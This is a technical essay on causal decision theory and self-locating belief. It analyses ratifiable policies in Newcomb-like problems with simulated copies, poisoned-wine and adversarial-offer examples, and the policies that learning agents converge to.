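If Dorothea expects to defect for certain, she needs a different model. At p = 0, F is 0.316 and rises at a rate of 1.265, but a single simulation could raise Theodora's probability of cooperating by at most 1 − 0.316 = 0.684. Two simulations at each waking are enough if Theodora cooperates with probability 0.316 when both defect and 0.949 when exactly one cooperates. What she does when both cooperate doesn't matter, because near p = 0 this is too rare to affect the slope. Cooperating in a simulation is worth 3 × 0.632 × 0.316 = 0.6.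 With four simulations and one real Dorothea, the lead of cooperating is (4/5) × 0.6 − (1/5) × 1.6 = 0.16, so defecting for certain is not ratifiable.

Dorothea therefore believes there are two simulations if she expects to cooperate and four if she expects to defect. Cooper and colleagues say that the simulations depend evidentially but not causally on her policy. She cannot add or remove simulations by acting differently now, and her policy is only evidence of how many there are, just as a two-boxer regards her choice as evidence of what is in the box. They compare the result to an equilibrium, in which the beliefs are correct given the policy and the policy is best given the beliefs.

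Such a model exists at every policy exactly when F is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope everywhere. Differentiability is necessary because sampling produces polynomials, which always have a slope. To show that it is also sufficient, even when F is very steep, the proof uses a rule that responds to whether the number of samples of some action reaches a threshold close to the expected number. If the agent randomises, each of the N samples has a probability of roughly 1/√N of deciding whether the total reaches the threshold. Their combined effect on the slope therefore grows like √N, so with enough samples the rule can reproduce any slope. If the agent never takes some action, the rule can respond to the first sample in which that action appears.

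Local models also cover the polynomial 4p(1 − p), which no fixed number of samples can reproduce exactly. At p = 1/2, this function equals 1 and its slope is zero. A dependant that takes the first action regardless of its samples matches both the value and the slope at that point.

### Credence without simulations

Cooper and colleagues' third method, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT), assigns credences directly to the dependants. It describes each one by two quantities, both of which may vary with the policy the agent expects to follow:

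- the weight ρ, which measures how strongly the dependant responds to the agent's policy;
- the transformation function τ, which states what the agent's act becomes if the agent is that dependant. If it chooses action a, the dependant acts with the probabilities τ(a).

Suppose the agent's policy π moves a small fraction ε of the way towards always taking action a. The weight and the transformation function must then satisfy

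F(π + ε(a − π)) = F(π) + ερ[τ(a) − F(π)],

apart from an error that shrinks faster than ε. As the agent's policy moves towards a, the dependant's policy moves towards τ(a) at ρ times the rate. The agent's credence in being at a decision point is proportional to the expected number of times it occurs multiplied by the weight of the dependant that acts there. An exact copy can have a weight of 1 and τ(a) = a, and if everything that depends on the policy is such a copy, the rule reduces to ordinary thirding. Anything that does not respond to the agent can have a weight of zero, in which case the agent gives no credence to being it.

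For Theodora, Cooper and colleagues choose a weight of 2. Her probability of cooperating changes at a rate of 0.4(1 − p)/F(p) as Dorothea's policy moves towards cooperating, and at −0.4p/F(p) as it moves towards defecting. Dividing these rates by the weight and adding F(p) gives Theodora's probability of cooperating after each choice:

- if Dorothea is Theodora and chooses to cooperate, F(p) + 0.2(1 − p)/F(p);
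- if she is Theodora and chooses to defect, F(p) − 0.2p/F(p).

The difference is 0.2/F(p). Theodora cooperates at the other waking with probability F(p), so cooperating raises the chance that she cooperates twice by 0.2, whatever p is. This increase is worth 0.6 to Dorothea.

For the real Dorothea, they choose a weight of 0.8 and let her choice take full effect, so that τ(a) = a. Dorothea acts once and Theodora twice, so the total weight is 0.8 + 2 × 2 = 4.8. Dorothea's credence that she is herself is 0.8/4.8 = 1/6, and her credence that she is Theodora at one of the two wakings is 5/6. Cooperating costs her 2 if she is herself, and its lead is

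(5/6) × 0.6 − (1/6) × 2 = 1/6.

These figures are correct only at p = 1/2. As Dorothea's policy moves towards cooperating, her actual probability of cooperating rises at the rate 0.8(1 − p). With a weight of 0.8 and τ(a) = a, the definition implies a rate of 0.8[1 − (0.8p + 0.1)] instead, and the two agree only when p is 1/2. Cooper and colleagues use the figures without this restriction, which is a slip. A weight of 1 works at every policy if τ turns a choice to cooperate into cooperation with probability 0.9 and a choice to defect into cooperation with probability 0.1. The credences are then 1/5 and 4/5, and the lead of cooperating is

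(4/5) × 0.6 − (1/5) × 1.6 = 0.16.

Cooperating for certain is still the only ratifiable policy, so the error does not affect their conclusion.

The main theorem about GGT covers every problem in which the dependence functions are differentiable. In these problems, a policy is ratifiable for a causal reasoner who uses GGT if and only if no small shift towards any action would raise the ex ante payoff at a positive initial rate. Every ex ante optimal policy meets this condition. The theorem does not cover predictors whose behaviour changes discontinuously at some policy, and for some of these predictors no reasonable theory of self-locating belief works.

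The proof extends the argument for exact copies. When the agent's policy shifts by ε towards a, each dependant's policy shifts by ερ towards its own τ(a). The payoff again changes by ε times a sum over decision points. Each term is the product of the expected number of times the point occurs, the weight of the dependant there, and the causal effect of acting on τ(a) instead of the dependant's usual policy. The product of the first two factors, divided by the total weight W, is the agent's credence in being at that point. The slope of the ex ante payoff towards a is therefore W times the expected gain from choosing a instead of following the policy.

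For the twins, the slope of the ex ante payoff is 0.8, so cooperating leads by 0.8/W for any permissible choice of weights. With a weight of 1 for Dorothea and 2 for Theodora, W is 5 and the lead is 0.16. The local model at p = 1 has three decision points and gives a lead of 0.8/3, the 4/15 above.

Whenever a local or exact model with N simulations exists, GGT with weight N gives the same beliefs. But a weight need not correspond to a number of simulations. For example, a dependant with F(p) = p²/[p² + (1 − p)²] has F(1/2) = 1/2 and a slope of 2 there, and GGT allows a weight of 2. If Theodora followed the majority of five samples, the slope at p = 1/2 would be only 1.875, and no other rule for five or six samples gives a steeper slope. A simulation model with a fixed number of samples therefore needs at least seven. Cooper and colleagues prove that such gaps between the weight and the required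 number of simulations exist even if that number may be random and only its average counts.

### Beliefs about location, or a device?

A critic could say that Cooper and colleagues worked backwards from the answer they wanted. They derive the weights and transformation functions from the slope of F, which also determines how the ex ante payoff responds to the policy, so it is unsurprising that causal reasoning with these credences follows the ex ante payoff.

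The freedom to choose weights supports the charge. Weights have no upper limit and need only be large enough to keep the probabilities in τ between 0 and 1. Suppose Dorothea is certain that she will cooperate. She can give Theodora a weight of 1 and herself a weight of 198, which makes her 99% confident that she is the real Dorothea. To compensate, τ now implies that choosing to cooperate raises her own chance of cooperating by only about 0.4 percentage points. Cooperating still leads by 0.8/200 = 0.004, so she cooperates. With other weights, she could justify any credence strictly between 0 and 1 that she is the real Dorothea. Her credence about where she is should be less arbitrary than this, and the weight of 198 also requires her to believe something false about how well she controls her own behaviour.

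The strongest point in the defence is that the beliefs are not allowed to depend on the payoffs. Cooper and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a theory of self-locating belief. Suppose Theodora's cooperation at both wakings is worth only 1.5 to Dorothea, so that defecting is the best policy. With the same credences of 1/5 and 4/5, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is now (4/5) × 1.5 × 0.2 − (1/5) × 1.6 = −0.08, so she defects. The credences match how Theodora responds, and they lead to the right choice however much Dorothea values the result. Someone who picked credences to justify a desired action would have to change them when the payoffs changed.

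This restriction can make the task impossible. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with probability 2p when p is below 1/2 and always fills it otherwise. If 2M exceeds K, the ex ante optimal policy is to one-box half the time, which has an expected payoff of M + K/2. This policy is ratifiable only if the agent is indifferent between the two acts. Let c be the agent's credence that it is the predictor, and let e be the amount by which one-boxing would raise the chance of a full box if it is. The agent is indifferent only if ceM = (1 − c)K. If c and e cannot depend on the prizes, and the agent gives some credence to being the real person, this equation can hold for only one ratio of M to K. An agent that could adjust its beliefs to the prizes could always make it hold.

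The predictor's response has a corner at p = 1/2, so it has no slope there and neither local models nor GGT apply. Simulations with larger and larger samples can still approximate the response, because it is continuous. Each approximation rounds off the corner, and its best policy lies close to 1/2, at a point that depends on the payoffs. Because the policy adjusts to the payoffs, the agent's beliefs don't have to depend on them.

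GGT's credences also meet some minimal standards. The agent never gives credence to a decision point that has no chance of occurring. If an exact copy has some chance of existing, the agent gives some credence to being that copy, and thinks that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to do the same. But these standards are weak enough that the example with a weight of 198 satisfies them.

Independence from the payoffs does not fully answer the charge either, because F is also independent of them. To find the weights, Dorothea must already know how Theodora responds to small changes in her policy. With that knowledge she can calculate the slope of the ex ante payoff directly, without supposing that she might be Theodora. Cooper and colleagues say they want beliefs that justify good policies, not just the policies themselves. A belief independently supports a policy only if there is some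 reason to hold it other than that it leads to the policy.

A defender might reply that success is reason enough. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) holds that although evidential reasoners can expect to get rich in Newcomb problems, this does not vindicate their theory, because their success does not generalise. GGT looks better by that standard, since its theorem covers every differentiable dependence function and every set of payoffs. But the theorem guarantees only that the best policy is among the ratifiable ones, and an agent that settles on another ratifiable policy may do badly.

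A causal theorist could also adjust something other than the agent's beliefs about its location. The forum post *ACDT* keeps the machinery of CDT but lets the agent add acausal arrows to its causal diagram, and then try to work out which diagram represents the world. The post calls this a hacked version of CDT and admits that it lacks elegance. An added arrow at least makes explicit what a choice is supposed to influence, whereas GGT expresses a similar dependence as the agent's chance of being someone else.

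The credences are easiest to accept as beliefs when a predictor really runs copies of the agent and the agent knows how many. The number of copies is then a fact about the world, and thirding is a recognised, if disputed, response to it. Nothing similar supports a credence of 4/5 in being Theodora. Like the twins with differently coloured shoes, Dorothea could in principle find out which sister she is, and her sister's behaviour would still depend just as much on Dorothea's policy. Under GGT, she would then have to keep the same credence despite evidence that she is Dorothea. GGT makes more sense as a device for causal reasoning about correlated behaviour than as an account of what she should believe about where she is.

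## Stable policies that are far from the best

Under the theorems so far, an agent can follow the best policy but need not. An agent that expects to follow a bad ratifiable policy may have no causal reason to switch to a better one, and the loss can be very large.

### A majority of three simulations

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs three simulations and fills the opaque box if at least two of them one-box. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the box is full with probability

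F(p) = 3p² − 2p³,

and the ex ante payoff is M(3p² − 2p³) + (1 − p)K.

There are always four decision points, so thirding and halving both give credence 3/4 to being a simulation. A simulation's choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). One-boxing then gains M. If the agent is the real person, one-boxing loses K. The lead of one-boxing is therefore

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p)M − (1/4)K = [6p(1 − p)M − K]/4.

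An agent who expects to two-box has p = 0, and the first term disappears. If it is a simulation and takes one box, the other two outvote it and the real box stays empty. If it is the real person, it forgoes $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore ratifiable. With the usual prizes, the policies compare as follows:

| Probability of one-boxing | Lead of one-boxing | Ex ante payoff | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
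| **0** | −$250 | $1,000.00 | Yes |
| **About 0.00017** | $0 | $999.92 | Yes |
| **0.5** | $374,750 | $500,500.00 | No |
| **About 0.9998** | $0 | $1,000,000.08 | Yes |
| **1** | −$250 | $1,000,000.00 | No |

Always one-boxing is not ratifiable either, because if one simulation takes both boxes, the other two still form a one-boxing majority. The best policy takes both boxes about one time in 6,000 and earns, on average, eight cents more than always one-boxing.

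With these prizes, the trap is easy to escape. An agent that gives itself more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of one-boxing calculates that one-boxing is better, and few people are sure enough that they will two-box to put the chance lower than that. But if M is only $2,500, the threshold rises to about 7%, and an agent that stays below it earns $1,000, while the best policy earns about $2,535.

The predictor's rule matters even more. Suppose it fills the box only if all of twenty simulations one-box, so that F(p) = p²⁰. The best policy is to one-box with certainty, which earns $1,000,000 and is ratifiable. But a simulation's choice now matters only if the other nineteen all one-box. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to one-box or two-box, the chance of that is about 1 in 524,000, so two-boxing looks better. One-boxing looks better only if the agent already expects to one-box with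 a probability above about 0.59.

### Ratifiable and worst

One-boxing with probability 0.00017 earns less than any other policy, yet it is ratifiable. In the twin problem, cooperating with probability about 0.36 is also ratifiable, and it is the worst thing Dorothea can do. This happens because the thirder's lead is proportional to the slope of the ex ante payoff, which is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

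Small errors in the agent's beliefs about itself destabilize a policy at a valley bottom. If Dorothea thinks her probability of cooperating is slightly above 0.36, cooperating looks better, and if she thinks it is slightly below, defecting looks better. A causal theorist could rule out these two policies by requiring a policy to withstand such errors. Two-boxing in the majority problem would pass, because it is still the better option when p is slightly above zero.

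With three or more actions, an agent can also settle on a policy that is neither a peak nor one where its beliefs balance two opposing effects. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game that pays 5 only if the agent goes left, then right at a point that looks the same, and then makes the correct choice at a third point. An agent that always takes the central action at the first point earns nothing. If it shifted a small probability ε to an even mixture of left and right, it would earn 5ε²/4 on average. A causal reasoner sees no gain from deviating, because changing its action at only one point never wins the prize.

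### Ripples

Approximating a predictor with larger and larger samples can introduce additional ratifiable policies. Cooper and colleagues show that a contrived series of approximations can make almost any policy a limit of ratifiable policies.

Their construction uses a problem in which the agent gets 1 if the predictor takes a certain action and 0 otherwise, so the ex ante payoff is simply F(p). For example, let F(p) = 1/4 + p/2. The payoff rises steadily and only p = 1 is ratifiable. Now add a ripple:

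1/4 + p/2 + sin(3Np)/N.

The ripple is never higher than 1/N, so the approximation becomes more accurate as N grows. But the slope of the ripple varies between −3 and 3 however large N is, which is enough to overwhelm the original slope of 1/2. The payoff now rises and falls repeatedly, and its slope is zero twice in every interval of length 2π/(3N). Each of these points is a ratifiable policy. (A sine is not a polynomial, so the full construction replaces it with a polynomial that closely matches its values and slopes.)

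When N is 100, the error is at most 0.01, yet every policy is within about 0.02 of a ratifiable one. A policy with p of about 0.006 is at the peak of a ripple and earns 0.26, while the best policy earns about 0.75.

An agent has no reason to adopt such a strange model of its predictor. A natural safeguard is to accept a policy only if every series of approximations has ratifiable policies that approach it. A unique ex ante optimal policy always passes this test. Cooper and colleagues do not work out which other policies pass, though they expect the test to be far more restrictive.

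The safeguard removes the ripples but not the trap in the majority problem. The true payoff has a peak at p = 0, so any sufficiently close approximation also has a peak nearby, and every peak is ratifiable. The same reasoning applies to the valley bottom at 0.00017.

### Choosing among ratifiable policies

The obvious remedy, telling the agent to follow the best ratifiable policy, conflicts with CDT. In the majority problem, one ratifiable policy earns $1,000 and another earns $1,000,000. Nearly all of the difference arises because the three simulations change their choices together, but a causal reasoner controls only one choice. If an agent expects to two-box and changes its mind because of this comparison, it is counting effects that CDT excludes.

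The remedy also makes the ratifiability requirement redundant. Where the theorems apply, the best policy is always ratifiable, so choosing the best ratifiable policy is the same as choosing the best policy.

A causal theorist can reply that the copies are like players in a coordination game. They share one utility function, each does well to follow the best policy if the others do, and each knows that the others reason as it does. An agent with no settled view of its own behaviour may reasonably expect to follow the best policy, and it will be right if it acts on that expectation. This seems a fair use of causal reasoning, since the agent needs some belief about its policy and its evidence does not yet settle which policy it follows. The reply does not help an agent with a long record of two-boxing, because that agent's evidence suggests it will two-box again.

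The theorist could instead let the agent deliberate, starting with an equal chance of each act and gradually moving towards whichever looks better. This leads to the best policy in the majority and twin problems, but to two-boxing when the predictor requires twenty simulations to agree.

Another remedy is to judge whole policies as EDT does. An evidential reasoner using halving compares $1,000 from two-boxing with $1,000,000 from one-boxing, so it abandons two-boxing at once. But this means giving up CDT, and an evidential reasoner one-boxes even without supposing that it might be a simulation.

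EDT can also settle on a poor policy when the agent makes different observations at different points. In an example from *Imperfect-Recall Games*, an agent chooses left or right twice, at two points that look different, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and 0 otherwise. If it expects to go left at one point, it does best to go left at the other, whether it follows EDT or CDT. This remains true however large the prize for going right twice, so the loss has no upper limit. Only an agent that chooses for all its observations together is sure to avoid this loss.

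### The difficulty of finding a ratifiable policy

Once simulations replace the dependants, the problem becomes a game for one forgetful player, so results about how hard such games are to solve apply. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, and finding any ratifiable policy appears to be easier but can still be hard.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding a stable policy to high precision is at least as hard as any problem in a class called CLS (continuous local search). Problems in this class always have a solution that can be reached through repeated small improvements, but the number of steps may be enormous. No efficient method is known for the hardest of them. The result holds even if all decision points look alike and the agent's own choices are the only source of chance. *Imperfect-Recall Games* adds that an efficient method exists if moderate precision is enough.

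Finding a ratifiable policy becomes hard again if the agent wants a good one. Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any ratifiable policy reaches a given payoff. This is unsurprising, since the best ratifiable policy is also the best policy overall.

The search is harder for evidential reasoners. *Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that finding a policy that passes the test of EDT with halving is complete for the class PLS, even when each decision point offers only two actions. Most computer scientists believe that PLS is strictly larger than CLS. Checking a proposed policy is also harder, because an evidential reasoner must consider every way of mixing the actions, while a causal reasoner only has to compare the values of individual actions. No simple method for checking every mixture is known in general.

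The paper raises the question of whether causal reasoning is therefore more suitable for agents with limited computing power. It does take less computation, but only to find some ratifiable policy, which may be one that earns $1,000 when $1,000,000 was available. The hardness results also concern the worst cases among large problems. When a single probability p describes the whole policy, as in the majority problem, an agent can plot the payoff against p and read off the highest point.

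### What learning agents settle on

An agent that learns by trial and error may reach a ratifiable policy without any theory of choice. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that estimate each action's reward from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Such programs can learn the best policy in ordinary environments. Bell and colleagues consider environments that respond to the program's policy as well as its actions, such as a road where other drivers cut in front of a self-driving car because it is known to be cautious.

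They prove that if the program's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the policy it converges to is ratifiable. If some action had a higher reward under that policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the program would move towards that action. Their version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor that fills the opaque box with probability p, and it involves no simulations or self-locating beliefs. Whatever the program's policy is, the trials in which it takes both boxes pay more on average, so two-boxing is the only policy it can converge to if it keeps trying both actions.

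The loss can be larger than in Newcomb's problem. In another of their examples, both actions yield −100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of the first action, and the first action yields an extra 1. The best policy has p = 0.505 and yields about 0.50. But for any given p, the first action yields 1 more than the second, so the program can settle only on p = 1, which yields −24.

A program that stops exploring may keep one-boxing because it never learns that two-boxing pays more. A program can also learn to one-box if the predictor forecasts each action with fixed accuracy and the program cannot randomise unpredictably, because the environment is then an ordinary one.

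Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but a program may never reach one. In Death in Damascus, a program that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate cannot settle on choosing each city with equal probability. Bell and colleagues construct another problem, with three actions, in which a program that mixes its actions tends to move away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close.

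Simulations would change what a program learns if its record also included the choices of its simulated copies, each paired with the final payoff and not distinguished from real choices. The program's averages would then count each kind of decision point as often as it occurs, so its estimates would match the values that a causal reasoner assigns under thirding. A program facing a predictor that runs one faithful simulation would learn to one-box. If the predictor instead ran three and predicted the majority choice, a program that tried one-boxing in fewer than 1 in 6,000 of its choices would continue to estimate a higher payoff for two-boxing.

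In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well across many such environments.

Later work has tried to evaluate policies more directly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that considers a set of hypotheses about its environment and chooses the policy with the best expected reward under the least favourable one. The paper reports that the program finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. The program is a proof of concept for problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes. It avoids the trap, but it is not a causal reasoner, because it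 does not evaluate one act while holding the predictor's response fixed.

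## Predictors for which no self-locating belief works

In the problems so far, an agent could get stuck on a bad policy, but causal reasoning never ruled out the best policy or some series of policies approaching it. That guarantee assumes that dependants respond continuously to the agent's policy, so that a tiny change in the policy never makes their behaviour jump, and that copies of the agent randomise independently of one another. For each assumption, Cooper and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without it.

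### The poisoned wine

An agent receives a bottle of wine. The day before, a demon predicted whether the agent would drink it with any positive probability, and poisoned the wine if so. Drinking good wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0 and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100.

Let p be the probability that the agent drinks. If p is zero, the wine is good, but the agent leaves it and gets 0. If p is above zero, the wine is poisoned and the agent drinks it with probability p. The ex ante payoff is therefore −100p for every policy, and never drinking is the unique best policy. The payoff is continuous in p, even though the demon switches from never poisoning the wine at p = 0 to always poisoning it at any higher p.

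Simulation models and GGT need a demon that responds smoothly, so they do not apply at p = 0. Cooper and colleagues prove that no other theory of self-locating belief can take their place if it meets two conditions:

- **It is faithful.** If an exact copy of the agent has some chance of existing, the agent gives some credence to being that copy. It also believes that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to perform that act than choosing any other act would. The real agent counts as an exact copy of itself.
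- **It is not fanciful.** The agent gives no credence to situations that have no chance of occurring under its policy.

As before, the beliefs may not depend on the payoffs.

Suppose the agent expects never to drink. It could be in one of three positions:

- It is the demon, deciding whether to add the poison. Its choice makes no difference, because the person who receives the bottle will not drink. The payoff is 0 either way.
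- It is the person, and the wine is good. Under this policy the situation is certain to occur. A faithful theory therefore gives it some credence c above zero, and implies that choosing to drink raises the chance of drinking by some amount d above zero. Drinking good wine pays 1.
- It is the person, and the wine contains poison. Under this policy that cannot happen, so the agent gives it no credence.

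Drinking beats abstaining by c × d × 1, which is positive, so the agent wants to drink and never drinking is not ratifiable. The −100 does not enter the calculation because the agent is certain that the wine is good.

Other policies do no better. If p is above zero, the agent is certain that the wine contains poison, so if it is the person, it would rather abstain. If it is the demon, it has no reason to choose drinking either, unless it has the odd belief that choosing to drink would make poisoning less likely. The agent is then like the man who must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, except that he can settle on tossing a coin that Death cannot foresee, whereas any randomising by the agent guarantees the poison.

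Cooper and colleagues extend the proof to theories, such as the Lewisian halver's, on which an agent's existence at one point is evidence about what happens at later points. The result still holds if such a theory assigns zero credence to acts that the copies have no chance of performing.

### A demon made of simulations

Suppose instead that the demon runs N simulations of the agent and poisons the wine if any of them drinks. The wine is good with probability (1 − p)^N, and the ex ante payoff is

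p[101(1 − p)^N − 100].

When p is small, this is close to p − 101Np², which is highest at p = 1/(202N). That value of p is exact for one simulation and within half a per cent for any larger number.

| Simulations | Best policy: drink one time in | Chance of poison | Ex ante payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 202 | 0.495% | 0.00248 |
| **10** | about 2,013 | 0.496% | 0.000248 |
| **1,000** | about 201,000 | 0.496% | 0.00000248 |

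The best policy is ratifiable under thirding, as it must be when every dependant has an exact simulation model. With one simulation, the agent has credence 1/2 in being each copy. If it is the person, drinking raises the expected payoff by 201/202 − 100/202 = 0.5. If it is the simulation, drinking makes the demon poison wine that the person will drink one time in 202, which lowers the expected payoff by 101/202 = 0.5. The two effects cancel, so the agent is indifferent. For each N, the slope of the ex ante payoff is zero at only one policy, so no other policy is ratifiable.

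As N grows, drinking remains worth about 0.5 to the person at the best policy. The loss from drinking in any one simulation shrinks to about 0.5/N, but the losses across all N simulations still balance the person's gain. With the original demon and p = 0, that balance disappears because nobody is going to drink. Poisoning the wine then does no harm, and only the appeal of drinking good wine remains.

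An agent that expects never to drink is right to start drinking very occasionally if it faces any finite number of simulations. Doing so is a mistake only when the predictor is infinitely precise, and even then the agent can make the average loss as small as it likes. For example, an agent that adopts the best policy for 1,000 simulations and then meets the original demon loses about 0.0005 on average.

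This success is partly luck, because in another problem with a jump, the best policies under the approximations might not approach the right one. The theorem about continuous predictors does not apply here, since no number of simulations approximates the demon well for every policy at once. For any N, an agent that drinks with probability 1/N goes undetected by all N simulations about 37% of the time, or somewhat less often when N is small.

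### Could there be such a demon?

A demon that only watches simulations cannot do what the example requires, because no finite number of simulations would catch every positive probability of drinking. To have a 95% chance of catching an agent that drinks one time in a million, it would need about three million simulations. Neal argued in 2026 that nearly perfect prediction requires simulating a person's thoughts. If he is right, a demon could at most run some finite number N of simulations. He also finds that when a predictor in Newcomb's problem runs several unreliable simulations, a participant may do best by choosing at random, much as the drinker does here.

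A demon that reads the agent's policy is harder to dismiss. If the agent is a program with a limit on its running time, the demon could in principle check every possible output of the program's random number generator to see whether any leads to drinking. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the related point that even if nobody can predict how a coin will land, the decision to consult it should be as predictable as any other. Such a demon needs to notice only that the agent plans to leave the matter to chance, so it does not have to measure a tiny probability.

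The example also needs an agent that can make p exactly zero. If the agent always has some small chance of drinking by mistake, the demon poisons the wine whatever the agent intends. Knowing this, a causal reasoner will avoid the wine as far as it can, which is also the best policy available to it. The impossibility result therefore requires perfect self-control as well as perfect prediction, so it is less worrying for causal reasoners who will face only real predictors.

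### Which condition could a defender give up?

One option is to allow credence in situations that cannot occur. Suppose an agent expects never to drink but still thinks, as the person, that the wine contains poison with probability r. Drinking is then worth (1 − r) − 100r, which is negative once r exceeds 1/101, so a 1% credence in this impossible situation would be enough to make the agent abstain.

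However, r must not depend on the payoffs. If the poison caused only a mild headache, with a payoff of −0.1, never drinking would still be the unique best policy, but r would have to be at least 91%. For a poison with payoff −L, r must be at least 1/(1 + L). The only credence that works for every poison is 1, so the agent would have to be certain that the wine contains poison even though the wine certainly contains none.

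This belief is not completely arbitrary, since it would be correct if p were even slightly above zero. Game theorists also consider situations that a player's plan rules out. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass look for strategies that players choose before the game starts and that remain optimal even at points the players never expect to reach. But that requirement concerns what players should do if they did reach such a point. The agent with the wine is at a point that its policy guarantees it will reach, and it would have to believe that it was somewhere else.

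A defender could instead give up faithfulness. The agent might be certain that it is the demon and not the person holding the bottle, or it might believe that choosing to drink has no effect on whether it drinks. Either belief makes abstaining ratifiable, but only because it leaves the agent indifferent, with no causal reason to drink or to abstain.

Cooper and colleagues' other impossibility result shows that dropping both conditions leads to the same indifference elsewhere. Suppose a dependant acts twice, and each time takes the first of two actions with a probability equal to p rounded down to a multiple of 0.1. The agent gets 0 if the dependant never takes the first action, 1 if it takes it once and v if it takes it twice. Writing F for the rounded probability, the ex ante payoff is

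2F(1 − F) + vF².

Because F changes in steps, F = 0.5 is best for all v from about −0.22 to 0.18. For these values of v, every policy with 0.5 ≤ p < 0.6 is optimal.

A causal reasoner who expects to follow one of these policies may think the dependant is equally likely to take either action on the other occasion. Taking the first action now gains 1 if the dependant does not take it on the other occasion, and v − 1 if it does, for an average of v/2. The agent therefore prefers the first action if v is 0.1 and the second if v is −0.1. But the optimal policies mix the two, so they are ratifiable only if the agent is indifferent in both cases. A different belief about the other occasion would change the value of v at which the agent is indifferent, but there would still be at most one. Since the agent's beliefs are not allowed to depend on v, it can be indifferent in both cases only if it thinks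 its choice has no effect on the dependant. It is then indifferent between all acts, so every policy that mixes the two actions is ratifiable, however bad.

Making the steps smaller brings the dependant as close as one likes to an exact copy, for which thirding gives useful advice. Yet a theory that required every optimal policy to be ratified would give no advice about mixed policies if the copy's probabilities moved in steps, however tiny. It seems better to keep both conditions and treat a jump as an idealisation of a steep but smooth response, to which GGT applies.

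### The adversarial offer

The assumption of independent randomisation fails in a variant of Adversarial Offer, a problem that Oesterheld and Conitzer devised against causal reasoners. In the original, a seller offers boxes for $1 each and puts $3 in each box that she predicts the buyer will not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. A causal reasoner who cannot randomise still buys a box, and loses $0.25 on average.

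The seller does not need to be that accurate. If she is right 55% of the time about which box the buyer takes, she can put $2.10 in the other box instead of $3. The buyer still thinks that at least one box is worth $1.05 or more, but the box he takes is worth only 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95. A scheme like this can work at any accuracy above 50%. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost against human players, over some 2.2 million rounds.

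They also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

In Cooper and colleagues' version, the predictor runs one simulation of the agent. If the simulation takes a box, the predictor puts $3 in the other one. If it takes neither, the predictor puts $3 in a box chosen at random. The simulation and the real agent have the same policy.

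If the agent and its simulation randomise independently, the best policy is to take each box half the time. The real agent then finds the money with probability 1/2 and gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. This is also the only ratifiable policy under thirding. If the agent is real, taking either box is worth $0.50 more on average than taking neither. If it is the simulation, its choice does not matter, because the real agent is equally likely to take either box. Causal reasoning therefore supports the same policy as the ex ante view, and the predictor loses money on average.

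### Copies that share their random choices

Now suppose the simulation and the real agent always make the same random choices. This is easy to arrange with software, since a predictor that copies a program can also copy the starting value of its random number generator. Whichever box the real agent takes, the simulation took it too, so the box is empty. Every purchase loses $1, so the best policy is to take nothing.

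A causal reasoner who expects to buy nothing still wants to buy a box. If the reasoner is real, the money is equally likely to be in either box, so buying one is worth $0.50. If the reasoner is the simulation, the real agent will buy nothing, so the simulation's choice has no effect on the payoff. With equal credence in the two possibilities, buying a box is worth $0.25 more than buying nothing.

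Changing the credences does not help. Whatever the agent expects its copy to do, the box the copy is less likely to take has at least a 50% chance of holding the money. If the agent is real, buying that box has an expected gain of at least $0.50. If the agent is the simulation, choosing that box is at least as good as choosing neither, because the $3 then goes into the box that the real agent is more likely to take. The agent therefore buys a box if it gives any credence to being real and believes that, if it is real, its choice takes effect.

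The proof that thirding works for exact copies doesn't apply here, because it relied on a policy shift of size ε changing two choices in the same run with probability of only order ε². When the copies share their random choices, a shift of size ε from taking nothing towards taking box 1 makes both copies switch together with probability ε. The ex ante payoff therefore falls at a rate of $1 per unit of ε. A causal reasoner adds up the effects of changing one copy at a time, which are +$0.50 for the real agent and zero for the simulation, and concludes that the payoff will rise.

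A coin flip does not make the agent unpredictable either if the coin lands the same way for both copies. Suppose the agent plans to take box 1 on heads and box 2 on tails. When it sees heads, it can infer that its copy also saw heads and took box 1, so it now wants box 2.

Even a private coin doesn't protect the agent if the predictor responds to the decision to use it. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. A buyer who expects to randomise would then rather take nothing, but a buyer who expects to take nothing would rather buy a box. No policy is ratifiable, for much the same reason as in the wine example. The seller responds to the slightest chance of a different choice as she would to a 50% chance. In the version with four simulations, where the response is smooth, the best policy is ratifiable again.

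In another version, the seller watches the buyer and removes the money if he tosses a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so a causal reasoner picks a box without tossing it and loses money as before.

### When the agent cannot randomise at all

Without any random device, the agent in the simulated offer has three policies, and none is ratifiable:

| The agent expects to take | The $3 is in | It would rather take |
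|---|---|---|
| **Box 1** | Box 2 | Box 2 |
| **Box 2** | Box 1 | Box 1 |
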